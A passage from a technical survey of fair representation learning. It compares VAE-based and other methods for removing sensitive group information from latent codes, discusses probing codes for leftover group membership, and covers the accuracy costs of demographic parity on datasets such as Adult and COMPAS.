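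Louizos and colleagues tested the VFAE on Adult, on 1,000 German credit applicants and on 147,473 patients, and published the results as charts without numbers. On Adult, the MMD penalty considerably reduced the parity gap compared with the same VAE without it, but an older method that sorts people into clusters had both the smallest gap and the highest accuracy. The paper doesn't make clear which groups the Adult gap compares, because the text names age as the sensitive attribute while a plot of the codes distinguishes men from women. Only 15% of patients went to hospital, and every classifier seems to have predicted "no" for everyone, so the patient data show little about the gap.

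### A smaller parity gap can mean a larger equalized odds gap

FairDisCo, a 2022 method, replaces the MMD with a penalty on distance covariance. Yamada, Konishi and Kawahara (2026), in *Predictive Fair Representation Learning with Variational Autoencoders*, write the penalty as

$$\mathcal{L}_{dc} = \sum_a \int \big|p(z,a)-p(z)\,p(a)\big|^2\,dz$$

which is zero when the code is independent of the group. If a share $p$ of people have $a=1$, this equals $2p^2(1-p)^2$ times the integrated squared difference between the two groups' code distributions. The penalty is therefore weaker when one group is small. COMPAS, a table of criminal defendants used to predict reoffending, is 81% male, so a given difference between men's and women's codes costs less than half as much there as in a balanced table.

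Yamada and colleagues extended the method to PdFairDisCo, which also uses the label $y$. It adds a triplet loss that pulls together the codes of people with the same label and pushes apart the codes of people with different labels. They compared both methods with a plain VAE of the same architecture, using eight-dimensional codes, random forests as predictors and sex as the sensitive attribute. Their equalized odds gap is the difference in true positive rates plus the difference in false positive rates. These are averages over ten runs:

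| Dataset | Accuracy, VAE | Accuracy, FairDisCo | Accuracy, PdFairDisCo | Equalized odds gap, VAE | Equalized odds gap, FairDisCo | Equalized odds gap, PdFairDisCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.813 | 0.798 | 0.835 | 0.099 | 0.329 | 0.066 |
| COMPAS | 0.629 | 0.585 | 0.632 | 0.399 | 0.170 | 0.154 |
| Credit Default | 0.794 | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.035 | 0.026 | 0.027 |
| German Credit | 0.762 | 0.687 | 0.707 | 0.378 | 0.439 | 0.522 |

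The German results are mostly noise. The splits left only about 45 applicants for testing, and the gaps have standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.22 across runs.

On Adult, FairDisCo's equalized odds gap is more than three times that of the plain VAE, which could mean either that it failed or that it succeeded in removing group information. When the code has the same distribution among men and women, every predictor that uses only the code has the same rate of positive predictions for both. If base rates differ, a useful predictor must then have different error rates for the two sexes.

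Yamada and colleagues do not report a parity gap, but their figures fit this explanation. The true positive rates differ by 0.03 and the false positive rates by 0.30, which makes most sense if "positive" meant low income. The large difference would then be among high earners. Here are invented rates that match these figures, with base rates of 30% for men and 10% for women:

| Group | High earners predicted high | Others predicted high | Share predicted high |
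|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 30% | 6% | 13.2% |
| Women | 60% | 9% | 14.1% |

The parity gap is only about one percentage point, but the equalized odds gap is 0.33. With two men for every woman, accuracy is 79%, close to the published 79.8%.

PdFairDisCo has nearly equal error rates across groups on Adult. Its parity gap would be around 10 points by the earlier formula for predictors with equal error rates, so it is probably fairer than FairDisCo on equalized odds and less fair on demographic parity.

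### Giving the sensitive attribute its own coordinates

Creager and colleagues instead divide the code into two parts. In their Flexibly Fair VAE (FFVAE), $b$ has one coordinate for each sensitive attribute, and $z$ holds everything else. The encoder sees only the row $x$, so the model needs group labels during training but not afterwards. The encoders of the VFAE and FairDisCo take $a$ as an input, so they need it for every new person too. FFVAE training maximises

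$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z,b)+\alpha\log p(a|b)\big]-\gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(q(z,b)\,\Big\|\,q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z,b|x)\,\|\,p(z,b)\big)$$

- The reconstruction term, $\log p(x|z,b)$, is the same as in an ordinary VAE. The decoder uses both parts of the code.
- The predictiveness term, $\alpha\log p(a|b)$, ties each coordinate $b_j$ to one attribute $a_j$. The logistic function turns $b_j$ directly into a probability, without another network. A value of 2 means an 88% probability that the person belongs to the group. Before multiplying by $\alpha$, the term is then −0.13 if the person does and −2.13 if not.
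- The disentanglement term, with weight $\gamma$, penalises dependence among the coordinates of $b$ and between $b$ and $z$. It resembles FactorVAE's penalty and needs the same kind of second network, but it treats $z$ as a single block, so the coordinates within $z$ may depend on one another.
- The last KL term keeps the code close to the prior, as in an ordinary VAE.

To make predictions fair with respect to $a_j$, the user deletes $b_j$ or replaces it with random noise. For a combination of attributes, such as being Black and female, the user deletes both coordinates. The same encoder can therefore be used with several definitions of the groups, whereas an encoder trained to remove only sex from its code has to be retrained to remove race as well.

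Deletion works only if the labels and the penalty have both done their job. With a single attribute, suppose $b$ captures everything the row reveals about $a$, so that $p(a|z,b)=p(a|b)$, and suppose $z$ is independent of $b$. Then

$$p(a|z)=\int p(a|b)\,p(b|z)\,db=\int p(a|b)\,p(b)\,db=p(a)$$

so $z$ contains no group information.

Without the penalty, $z$ could hold a second copy of the group information, and $b$ might capture only part of that information if the model were trained without the labels. The rotated code in the theory section had two nearly independent coordinates, and deleting either one still allowed a gap of 0.51.

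The two terms conflict when the sensitive attributes are correlated. If $b_1$ determined a person's race and $b_2$ determined their first language, independent coordinates would require race and language to be independent too. Training then trades off predicting the attributes against separating them.

### FFVAE on images and on neighbourhoods

Creager and colleagues first tested FFVAE on DSpritesUnfair, a version of dSprites in which shape and horizontal position are correlated. The VAE received labels for shape and scale, and the predictor classified the object as being on the left or the right. The baselines were a β-VAE, a FactorVAE and an FFVAE with $\gamma=0$, which uses the labels but does not penalize dependence. For each baseline, they deleted the coordinate most correlated with the sensitive attribute, which required labels even for the VAEs trained without them.

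With shape as the sensitive attribute, FFVAE removed almost all of the parity gap and lost very little accuracy. None of the baselines reduced the gap by more than about 0.05. With scale, which is independent of position, every model was accurate and had a small gap, as expected from the theory.

The comparison somewhat favors FFVAE, because it shows each method's best accuracy at each gap over many settings, and FFVAE has two weights to vary, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$. The strength of the correlation is also uncertain. The published sampling rule adds a term for shape to a term for position, which would produce a weak negative correlation. The paper describes a positive one, so the rule is probably misprinted.

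The Communities and Crime table contains about 120 statistics on each of 1,994 US neighbourhoods. The sensitive attributes were the share of residents who are Black, the average income of Black residents, and the share who do not speak English well. The predictor had to identify neighbourhoods with a high rate of violent crime. Because each row describes a neighbourhood, a parity gap here compares groups of neighbourhoods rather than groups of people.

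The three attributes are correlated, so the terms of the objective conflict here. FFVAE was generally more accurate than the baselines at a given gap, but not for every combination of attributes. Creager and colleagues suggest that it was more accurate because it had extra information from the group labels. If so, part of its advantage does not come from separating the code.

FactorVAE tended to perform best among the baselines, which is some of the only evidence that disentanglement without labels can improve fairness on tabular data. It did better than the β-VAE, which also reduces how much information the code holds, and better than the FFVAE without a penalty, which had the group labels. Group information was apparently concentrated enough in FactorVAE's coordinates that deleting coordinates helped.

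However, the results are curves for one small tabular dataset, and they apply only after someone has used group labels to choose which coordinate to delete. Roy and colleagues deleted no coordinates, so their failure to find a link with disentanglement does not contradict FactorVAE's good result here.

### Matched pairs

*Learning Fair Representation via Distributional Contrastive Disentanglement* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2022) also splits the code, but avoids the second network that FFVAE needs, because adversarial training with such a network is often unstable. Its model, FarconVAE, trains on pairs of people who have the same label $y$ but belong to different groups. For example, the clerk in Adult's first row might be paired with a similar woman who also earns 50,000 dollars or less.

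The loss pulls the non-sensitive parts of the two codes together, pushes the sensitive parts apart, and keeps the two parts of each code distinct. The decoder must also rebuild the clerk's row from his own sensitive part and the woman's non-sensitive part, which only works if their non-sensitive parts are interchangeable. The predictor then uses only the non-sensitive part.

Oh and colleagues report better fairness than earlier methods on tabular, image and text data. But because both people in a pair have the same label, the method is designed for class-conditional invariance, so a parity gap would remain wherever base rates differ between groups.

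### Inferring missing group labels

Many people decline to state their race or sex, so the group labels may be incomplete. Wang, Wu and colleagues designed FDVAE to infer the missing labels (*Towards Fairness with Limited Demographics via Disentangled Learning*, IJCAI 2025). FDVAE divides the latent code into a part related to the group and a part that is not, and estimates the missing labels from the group-related part.

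To separate the parts, FDVAE penalises their maximal correlation, the highest correlation obtainable by applying a function to each. Unlike an ordinary correlation, this is zero only if the parts are independent. A fairness loss estimates the parity gap, weighting each person by their inferred probability of belonging to each group.

Wang and colleagues hid 10% to 40% of the labels in each group and compared FDVAE with six methods designed to work without group labels. These are their results with sex as the sensitive attribute, for FDVAE and the three baselines with the smallest parity gaps on COMPAS:

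| Method | Accuracy, Adult | Parity gap, Adult | Accuracy, COMPAS | Parity gap, COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDVAE | 0.841 | 0.068 | 0.652 | 0.091 |
| FairRF | 0.829 | 0.084 | 0.632 | 0.119 |
| FairDA | 0.823 | 0.088 | 0.612 | 0.095 |
| FairKD | 0.847 | 0.102 | 0.653 | 0.115 |

FDVAE had the smallest gap on both tables with little or no loss of accuracy, although its lead over FairDA on COMPAS was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. The comparison gives FDVAE an advantage, because it was given the sex of at least 60% of the people in each group, which the baselines were not designed to use.

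The inferred labels probably contributed little. On Adult, FDVAE recovered the hidden sex labels with 67.5% accuracy when few were missing, but about 67% of the people in the dataset are men. Always guessing "man" might do even better, because Wang and colleagues hid labels twice as often in the favoured group. If that group is men, about 80% of the hidden labels are "man".

Removing either the independence penalty or the fairness loss from FDVAE made its predictions less fair. This suggests that splitting the code helped, but the experiments don't isolate the effect of the split, because the predictor uses both parts of the code, including the group-related one, and depends on the fairness loss to keep the gap small. The paper's final formula for this loss contains only quantities that the main model cannot change, so the experiments probably used the paper's earlier version, which includes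 the model's own predictions.

### A separate code for what the label and the group share

All these splits must put each feature on one side or the other. Marital status in the Adult dataset is related to both income and sex, so it doesn't fit on either side. *CAD-VAE* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) adds a part to the latent code for such features. AAAI published a version by Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in its computer vision track.

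CAD-VAE has four codes: $z_Y$ for the label, $z_S$ for the sensitive attribute, $z_R$ for what the two share, and $z_X$ for the rest. During training, one classifier predicts $y$ from $z_Y$ and $z_R$, and another predicts $a$ from $z_S$ and $z_R$. The main penalty is meant to minimise $I(\hat{y};\hat{a}\,|\,z_R)$, the information that the two predictions share once $z_R$ is known. In practice, it trains the encoder so that other classifiers cannot predict $a$ from $z_Y$ or $y$ from $z_S$. A further term keeps $z_R$ from encoding all the information about $y$ or $a$.

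The final predictor receives only $z_Y$, so it loses the shared features as well as the sensitive ones. Discarding the shared features still lowers accuracy, even though the model encodes them separately.

All the tests are on images. Ma and colleagues tuned every method for equalized odds, and CAD-VAE had the smallest equalized odds gap on all four main datasets. It had the smallest parity gap on none of them:

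| Dataset | Parity gap (accuracy), CAD-VAE | Parity gap (accuracy), FFVAE | Parity gap (accuracy), FairDisCo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, smiling | 0.112 (0.923) | 0.072 (0.892) | 0.051 (0.839) |
| UTKFace, over 35 | 0.137 (0.817) | 0.201 (0.766) | 0.200 (0.766) |
| Dogs and Cats | 0.090 (0.773) | 0.110 (0.729) | 0.111 (0.680) |
| Coloured digits | 0.118 (0.977) | 0.092 (0.952) | 0.136 (0.949) |

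CAD-VAE had the smallest parity gaps for three other CelebA labels, but its gap for "attractive" was still 0.29. The method also needs both $y$ and $a$ for every training example. The design is not specific to images, but its image results are weak evidence of how it would perform on tabular data, where far more of the features may belong in $z_R$.

### Which ingredient reduces the gap?

Group labels alone are not enough. On DSpritesUnfair, FFVAE trained with group labels but without its independence penalty barely reduced the gap. Ma and colleagues found something similar on Facet, a set of photographs, when they applied CAD-VAE to the output of a fixed image encoder. Worst-group accuracy was 70% with the full method and 20% without the penalty on shared information.

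An independence penalty without labels also did little on DSpritesUnfair, where FactorVAE was no better than the other baselines. The labels seem to make the penalty more effective. On images with independent factors, Creager and colleagues found that MIG rose with $\alpha$, the weight on predicting the group. Raising $\gamma$ also increased MIG when $\alpha$ was at least 300, but reduced it when $\alpha$ was low, probably because training became unstable.

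FFVAE has to delete $b$ because training deliberately puts group information there, which a predictor could otherwise use. The VFAE has no coordinates to delete, but its MMD penalty still lowered the gap on Adult. In the image comparison by Ma and colleagues, FFVAE and FairDisCo had almost the same parity gap on two of the four datasets, and each had the smaller gap on one of the other two. Reserving coordinates makes it convenient to choose the protected attribute later, but there is little sign that it produces smaller gaps than removing group information from the whole code.

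The VAE may not be necessary either. Yamada and colleagues trained an ordinary neural network to predict the label, with an MMD penalty on its last hidden layer. On Adult, this network had an accuracy of 0.845 and an equalized odds gap of 0.097, compared with 0.835 and 0.066 for PdFairDisCo. The two models were also close on COMPAS and Credit Default, and the ordinary network was much better on the small German table.

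Some of the fairness also comes from losing information in general. *Fair Representations by Compression* (2021) argues that compressing the code is enough and that disentanglement may be too restrictive. One of its fair baselines is a β-VAE trained without group labels. Random noise has a similar effect. Louizos and colleagues made predictions from random draws of the code instead of the means because the noise made the codes reveal less about the group. On CelebA, Creager and colleagues found that predictors trained on the means were more accurate but had much larger parity gaps. A method tested on random draws may therefore have larger parity gaps when someone uses its means.

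The successful methods all include a penalty on the code or the predictions that uses $a$ directly. This differs from disentanglement in the β-VAE or FactorVAE sense, where each coordinate is meant to capture its own factor. FFVAE's objective does not require that within $z$. FFVAE's results support separating the sensitive attribute from everything else, but they give no reason to expect a smaller gap from separating other factors, such as education and working hours, from each other.

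## Attempts to recover group membership from codes

A predictor may leave group information unused, so a test of the code itself needs a probe.

### How to probe a code

Creager and colleagues call the procedure an audit. They split the data in two, train the encoder on one part, freeze it, and train a classifier on codes from the other part. They then measure the classifier's performance on a separate test set. To test whether the encoder recovers group membership from other features, the analyst also has to withhold $a$ from the input. If the two sex columns stay in the Adult data, an accurate classifier may show only that the encoder copied them.

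An audit can also test whether group information is stored in its own coordinates. FFVAE reserves the coordinate $b$ for this information, so Creager and colleagues trained one probe on $b$ alone and another on the rest of the code. On DSpritesUnfair, a higher weight $\alpha$ on the group labels made group membership easier to predict from $b$ and harder to predict from the rest. With $\alpha$ at zero, which makes the model a FactorVAE, the probe on the rest did slightly worse than a classifier that saw only the five other true factors. The independence penalty therefore reduced how much group information the probe could recover, even without the labels.

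A probe's accuracy on the codes means little unless it is compared with the majority rate, which is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group, and with the accuracy of a probe on the raw columns, which shows how much group information the encoder received. If both probes predict sex with 80% accuracy, the encoder has probably removed little of the information about sex.

Accuracy above the majority rate also translates into a parity gap. Let $m$ be the share of the larger group. A probe is itself a predictor, and for a given accuracy its gap is smallest when it is right about everyone in the larger group. The largest gap that the code allows is therefore at least

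$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - m}{1 - m}$$

Many papers instead report AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Guessing gives 0.5 whatever the group sizes. For any probe, some cut-off on its score produces a gap of at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-\text{AUC})}$. If the probe is the best possible, no predictor that uses only the code can have a gap above $2\,\text{AUC}-1$. If the best possible probe has an AUC of 0.6, the largest possible gap is therefore between 11 and 20 percentage points.

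A probe can miss group information that a code contains. Logistic regression learns a slope of zero on the earlier coordinate that differs between men and women only in its spread, so it does no better than guessing. A probe that predicts "woman" whenever the same coordinate lies between −0.68 and 0.68 has a balanced accuracy of 66%.

On the patient data, Louizos and colleagues found that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, recovered information about age from the VFAE's code that logistic regression missed. But on photographs of faces under five lighting conditions, logistic regression recovered the lighting from the VFAE's code 56.5% of the time, and the more flexible random forest only 43.5%. It therefore makes sense to try several probes and rely on the most successful one.

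Overfitting can also make a code appear free of group information. In *Exploring How Fair Model Representations Relate to Fair Recommendations*, Vassøy, Kille and Langseth (2026) point out that a probe that has memorised its training codes may classify new ones almost at random, which gives an AUC near 0.5. They suspect this explains some of the perfect scores in earlier work. They argue that in other cases researchers tested the model on the same people it was trained on, whose group membership it had already learned to filter out.

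### A code that passed one test and failed another

Results can depend heavily on who does the probing, as they did for the VFAE. Louizos and colleagues concluded from their charts that it was best at removing sensitive information from Adult. Moyer, Gao and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training*, retested it and found that a probe could predict sex with 88% accuracy. They also note that some papers name age as Adult's sensitive attribute but follow a preprocessing scheme that specifies gender, which may explain the confusion in the VFAE paper.

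Their own VAE penalises an upper bound on the information that the code holds about the group:

$$I(z;a) \le \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,q(z)\big)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x|z,a)\big] - H(x|a)$$

The first term falls when the code holds less information about the row. The second falls when the decoder, which receives $a$ directly as in the VFAE, reconstructs the row well. The last term is a constant. These are the results on Adult with 30-dimensional codes:

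| Code | Probe accuracy for sex | Largest possible gap is at least | Accuracy for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always guess the majority) | 67.5% | 0 points | 75.2% |
| VFAE | 88.2% | 64 points | 84.2% |
| An adversarial method | 88.8% | 66 points | 83.1% |
| Moyer and colleagues | 77.6% | 31 points | 84.2% |

The values in the third column were calculated with the formula above and do not come from the paper. The new penalty removed much more information about sex than the VFAE did, with no loss of accuracy for income, but a predictor using the remaining information could still have a 31-point gap. The table does not include a probe on the raw columns, so it does not show how much information any method removed.

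On the German credit dataset, the probe on the new code predicted group membership with 69.8% accuracy, below the 72.5% it would get by always predicting the larger group. The probe probably overfitted, or the small test set made its score unreliable. With only 1,000 applicants, this result is weak evidence that the code contains no information about the group.

### Withheld attributes in self-organizing maps

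Bingham and colleagues asked whether a model's codes would still reflect attributes the model was not given. Their method, SOMtime, uses a self-organizing map, which is a grid of prototype rows. Training moves the prototypes towards the data so that neighbouring prototypes resemble each other. The method gives each person three coordinates, two for the closest prototype's position on the grid and one for the distance to that prototype.

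The first dataset contained answers to 22 World Values Survey questions on ethics and morals in five countries, with age withheld. The second was Census-Income, a larger dataset related to Adult, with age, income and capital gains withheld. On the census data, Bingham and colleagues also deleted every column whose correlation with the withheld attribute exceeded 0.3, which left 25 of 40 columns. The table compares the third coordinate of SOMtime with the best result for an autoencoder and the best for any of the five baselines. The scores are Spearman correlations, which compare the ranks of two variables.

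| Data and withheld attribute | SOMtime | Autoencoder | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, age | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| Germany, age | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| Romania, age | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| China, age | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| United States, age | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| Census, age | 0.83 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Census, income | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Census, capital gains | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

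So deleting an attribute and its strongest proxies did not keep it out of the codes. The autoencoders' codes may also hold more information about the attribute than their low scores suggest. The largest autoencoder encoded the 22 Canadian answers in 22 coordinates and reconstructed them almost perfectly, with an error of 0.001, so its code must contain nearly all the information about age in the answers. The correlation was only 0.42 because the baselines were scored along straight lines through the code, and a nonlinear probe might have found more.

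Bingham and colleagues distinguish information that a probe can recover from "structured leakage", where the attribute follows a single direction. This resembles the difference between a code that contains group information and one that stores it in a separate coordinate. SOMtime produced a coordinate aligned with age without a disentanglement penalty.

The highest correlations need to be tested on new people. The published parameter count implies about 195,000 prototypes for 4,018 Canadians, or nearly 50 per person. With such a large map, the distance to the closest prototype may partly reflect accidents of training, such as the order of the rows. The experiment included no VAEs, so it does not show whether a β-VAE or FactorVAE would arrange age the same way.

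### Current tabular models

Many analysts now use tabular foundation models instead of training a model for each table. These transformers are pretrained on many tables and predict new rows from labelled examples in their input, without further training. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, probed the internal codes of nanoTabPFN, a small model of this kind, on census data from Alabama. They compared it with their own model, FairTFM, which has the same backbone but is trained to make the sensitive attribute hard to predict. A weight $\lambda$ sets the strength of this training.

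| Input to the probe | AUC for the sensitive attribute | Some predictor has a gap of at least |
|---|---|---|
| Raw columns | 0.783 | 34 points |
| nanoTabPFN code | 0.746 | 29 points |
| FairTFM code, $\lambda$ = 25 | 0.542 | 4 points |

The last column again comes from the AUC formula. An ordinary tabular model thus retained most of the group information from the raw columns, even though it never received the sensitive attribute of the people it was classifying. FairTFM removed most of that information. At a lower weight of 0.7, the label was still fairly easy to predict, with an AUC of 0.805 compared with 0.834 before the intervention.

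Kenfack and colleagues call their probes linear, but they used XGBoost, a strong method based on decision trees, which makes FairTFM's low score more convincing. The scores are averages over sex, race and age, with a standard deviation of about 0.10 for nanoTabPFN, so one attribute may be much easier to recover than another. None of these models is a VAE, but the results show that a code can retain group information without a reconstruction term.

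### Why deterministic encoders keep group information

There is a theoretical reason to expect probes to succeed. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, consider a network whose layers multiply their input by a weight matrix, add a constant and apply an activation function. If the activation function is injective, meaning that it never gives two different inputs the same output, their theorem states that every layer holds exactly as much information about the group as the original row:

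$$I(z^{(i)};a) = I(x;a) \quad \text{for every layer } i$$

The proof treats each layer as a one-to-one relabelling of the rows, so anyone who knows a row's code could in principle look up the row and learn whatever it reveals about $a$. The entropies satisfy $H(z)=H(x)$ and $H(z|a)=H(x|a)$, so their differences, the mutual informations $I(z;a)$ and $I(x;a)$, are also equal.

The theorem's statement omits a necessary condition. A weight matrix can give different rows the same code even if the activation function never maps different inputs to the same output. For example, a matrix of zeros gives everyone the same code. On a finite table, however, ordinary trained weights will almost never give two different rows exactly the same code, even when the code has fewer coordinates than the row has columns.

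A code can preserve information without making it easy to use. Suppose a code has one coordinate, equal to the number of hours worked, with 0.001 added for women. If hours are whole numbers, the third decimal place reveals everyone's sex, but most probes would miss it. Cerrato and colleagues accept that a classifier may do worse on the code than on the raw data even though both contain the same information.

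They also list several ways out of the theorem:

- Computers round numbers, so two very close codes can become identical.
- ReLU, a common activation function, turns every negative number into zero and so can merge different rows.
- Quantized codes, which allow only a few values per coordinate, can merge rows too.
- Stochastic encoders add random noise, so a code no longer identifies its row.

An ordinary VAE belongs in the last group as long as its code is drawn at random from the posterior. The posteriors for a man's record and a woman's record can then overlap so much that nobody can tell which record a given code came from.

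### A large test with automated probes

Cerrato and colleagues tested the prediction on eight methods that use group labels and six datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German Credit, Bank Marketing, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. Each method minimised

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{fair}}$$

where the first loss measures errors on the label and the second measures group information or a substitute for it. They used 15 random splits per dataset, tuned each model over 100 random configurations, and retrained it with $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. The probes came from AutoML, software that automatically tries many kinds of classifier and settings. In total the study fitted about 225,000 models and 110,000 AutoML probes, which makes it much harder to blame a low score on a badly chosen probe.

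At high $\gamma$, the probes fell towards chance on the codes of four methods. Two were VAEs, the VFAE and the method of Moyer and colleagues (here called ICVAE), and two used quantized codes, one with random noise and one without. The probes stayed well above chance at many or all values of $\gamma$ for the other four methods, which were all deterministic and unquantized. Cerrato and colleagues show the VAE results only as charts, so they can't be compared exactly with the 88.2% and 77.6% that Moyer and colleagues reported. The VFAE may have done better here because the fairness loss had a higher weight.

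The pattern fits the theorem, but other results from the experiment suggest that the theorem does not fully explain it. A deterministic method with ReLU should have been able to remove group information, yet the probes did about equally well on its codes at every $\gamma$. The quantized method succeeded without noise, so randomness is not necessary.

The stochastic methods may also have lost information unrelated to group membership. The deterministic models generally predicted the label more accurately, and at $\gamma=1$ the label loss has zero weight, so nothing in the objective above discourages a code that carries no information. A probe at chance is therefore stronger evidence of selective removal if the same code still predicts the label well. The study did not include a β-VAE, FactorVAE or any other VAE trained for disentanglement without group labels.

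### Using the mean gives up the noise

The exemption for stochastic encoders covers only the random draws. The vector of means $\mu(x)$ is a deterministic output of the encoder, so the theorem applies to it whenever the encoder meets the other conditions. Researchers usually use the means as the code, so they lose the protection that the noise provides.

Drawing codes at random gives little protection if someone can draw repeatedly for the same person. In the earlier example, with means of 0.01 for men and −0.01 for women, a predictor that uses a single draw can have a gap of only 0.8 points. The average of 10,000 draws has a standard deviation of 0.01, and a predictor that uses it can have a gap of 68 points. The noise protects people only if each of them gets one draw, or very few, and the encoder stays private.

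On CelebA, Creager and colleagues got higher accuracy and larger parity gaps from the means than from draws, probably because the means lack noise. They were predicting heavy makeup, and one sensitive attribute was being male. Some of the details that the noise hides may both help predict makeup and reveal sex. When they used draws, they sampled each picture's code again for every batch, because a single fixed draw per picture led to overfitting.

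### From recoverable information to unequal outputs

The evidence is mixed on whether a probe's score predicts the parity gap. On Adult, the older clustering method in the study by Louizos and colleagues had the smallest gap, yet the random forest could still recover the sensitive attribute from its codes. On the German dataset, the probes could recover almost nothing about the attribute from the same method's codes, but its predictions still differed between groups. The small sample may explain the German result.

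Cerrato and colleagues found another case on COMPAS, where an adversarially trained network made fair decisions at high $\gamma$ but the AutoML probes could still predict race from its codes. They suggest that a weak final classifier can produce this pattern. If the label is correlated with the group, a classifier that predicts the label poorly also fails to reproduce much of the difference between groups.

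Vassøy and colleagues studied the relationship in most detail, using VAEs that recommend films. The main dataset, MovieLens, has about 6,000 users and 3,500 films. Each row is a person and each column records whether they liked a film, so the data resemble a very wide table of zeros and ones. The VAE compresses the row, reconstructs it with noise, and recommends the 40 highest-scoring films that the person has not yet rated.

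The study compared two AUCs for each model. The representation AUC comes from a logistic regression that predicts sex or age group from the code, and the recommendation AUC comes from predicting the same attribute from the list of 40 films. Vassøy and colleagues made the prediction from films with both a neural network and a much simpler score. The simple score is the median, across the films on a person's list, of the share of each film's audience that belongs to the smaller group.

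For an ordinary VAE on simulated data, the representation and recommendation AUCs rose together in an almost perfectly straight line when measured with the simple score. The model passed most of the group differences in its codes on to its recommendations. The relationship was looser for VAEs modified to hide group information. On MovieLens, the recommendation AUC approached 0.5 when the representation AUC was still around 0.6, so a person's sex or age could barely be predicted from the recommended films but could still be predicted to some extent from the codes.

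Two models with the same representation AUC could also give quite different recommendations. One modified VAE removes or adds films in a user's history to disguise their group, and another filters the code with a network trained against an adversary. Which model had the lower recommendation AUC at a given representation AUC depended on the dataset. Ranking models by probe score can therefore give the wrong order for the fairness of their output.

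Vassøy and colleagues conclude that the representation AUC is at best an upper limit on how much group membership can influence the recommendations. Strictly, it is an upper limit only if the probe is the best possible one. Their probe on the codes was linear, and the decoder, a neural network, could use information that a linear probe misses. The recommendation AUC can also miss group differences, because the neural classifier often failed to beat 0.5 in simple tests where an AUC of 0.6 was achievable, and because differences may exist among films below the top 40.

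Within one method, however, hiding more information tended to reduce the gap. Across 120 census tasks, Kenfack and colleagues found an average demographic parity gap of 12.1 points for TabPFNv2.5 (a leading tabular model), 7.7 for FairTFM with $\lambda$ at 0.7, and 5.9 for FairTFM with $\lambda$ at 25. Accuracy also fell, from 77.0% to 72.9% and then 68.8%, so some of the improvement may come from weaker predictions.

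Someone who controls the final predictor learns more from measuring its gap directly than from probing the code. Probing matters more when an organisation shares codes with others, which Cerrato and colleagues consider the most distinctive use of fair representations. Sharing codes from the COMPAS network would be risky because, although the network's own decisions were fair, another user could train a different predictor on the same codes and bring the racial gap back.

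## Experiments that remove group information, and what is lost

Latent codes would be safer to share if they contained no group information. But removing it makes predictions less accurate when base rates differ between groups, and no method can avoid all of that loss.

### The least error that parity allows

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that if a predictor has no demographic parity gap, the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the difference in their base rates. The proof has two steps. If 31% of men are high earners and the predictor says yes to only 20% of men, it must be wrong about at least 11% of them. In general, with $e_a$ for the error rate in group $a$,

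$$\big|P(\hat{y}=1\,|\,a)-\pi_a\big| \le e_a$$

The distance between the two base rates can't exceed the sum of three smaller distances: from the men's base rate to the share of men predicted high, from there to the share of women predicted high, and from there to the women's base rate. The first and last are at most the two error rates, and the middle one is the parity gap. Therefore

$$e_0+e_1 \ge |\pi_1-\pi_0|-\Delta_{\text{DP}}$$

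In Zhao and Gordon's copy of the Adult dataset, 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women are high earners, a difference of 19.7 percentage points. If a classifier has no demographic parity gap, its error rates for men and women must add up to at least that difference, so at least one of them must be 9.85% or higher.

The bound does not specify how the errors are divided between men and women. Men make up 67.3% of the table. A predictor that classified every man correctly would predict yes for 31% of men, so to satisfy demographic parity it would have to predict yes for 31% of women too. It would be wrong about 19.7% of women, but its overall accuracy would still be 93.6%. If it instead classified every woman correctly and was wrong about 19.7% of men, its accuracy would be 86.7%. Training for overall accuracy therefore favours errors on the smaller group.

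Real predictors on Adult are right only about 84% of the time, so they already make more errors than the bound requires. They can sometimes reach near-parity by changing whom they are wrong about. Zhao and Gordon trained an ordinary neural network on Adult, then trained it against an adversary that tried to predict sex from its last hidden layer:

| Weight on the adversary | Overall error | Men's plus women's error | Parity gap | Smallest sum the bound allows |
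|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5 points | 18.9 points | 0.8 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6 points | 11.3 points | 8.4 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5 points | 3.2 points | 16.5 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0 points | 2.8 points | 16.9 points |

The last column gives the formula's results for their figures. A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and lowered accuracy by less than one point. Raising the weight to 50 lowered accuracy by another 3.5 points and barely changed the gap.

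Adversarial training is an easy way to get parity, but only for one predictor. Removing the group information from the code is harder. In the retest by Moyer and colleagues, a probe could still predict sex from an adversarially trained code with 89% accuracy.

### Fair normalizing flows

Parikh and colleagues tested removing group information from tabular data with a method introduced in *Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021). The method uses normalizing flows rather than VAEs. A flow maps each row to a code one to one, so running it backwards recovers the row exactly. The method trains one flow for each group until the two groups' codes have nearly the same distribution.

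Balunović and colleagues give an example with two columns. Group 0 has clusters at (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and group 1 has clusters at (−3, −3) and (3, −3). The label is positive when both values have the same sign. The second column reveals the group. If the encoder leaves group 0 unchanged and flips both signs for group 1, both groups have clusters at (−3, 3) and (3, 3), and the label is positive at (3, 3) in both. The code no longer reveals the group, but a classifier can still predict the label almost perfectly. Because half of each group has a positive label, the bound requires no errors.

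Flows also make the worst case computable. For columns with continuous values, the density of a code in group $a$ follows from the density of the row it came from:

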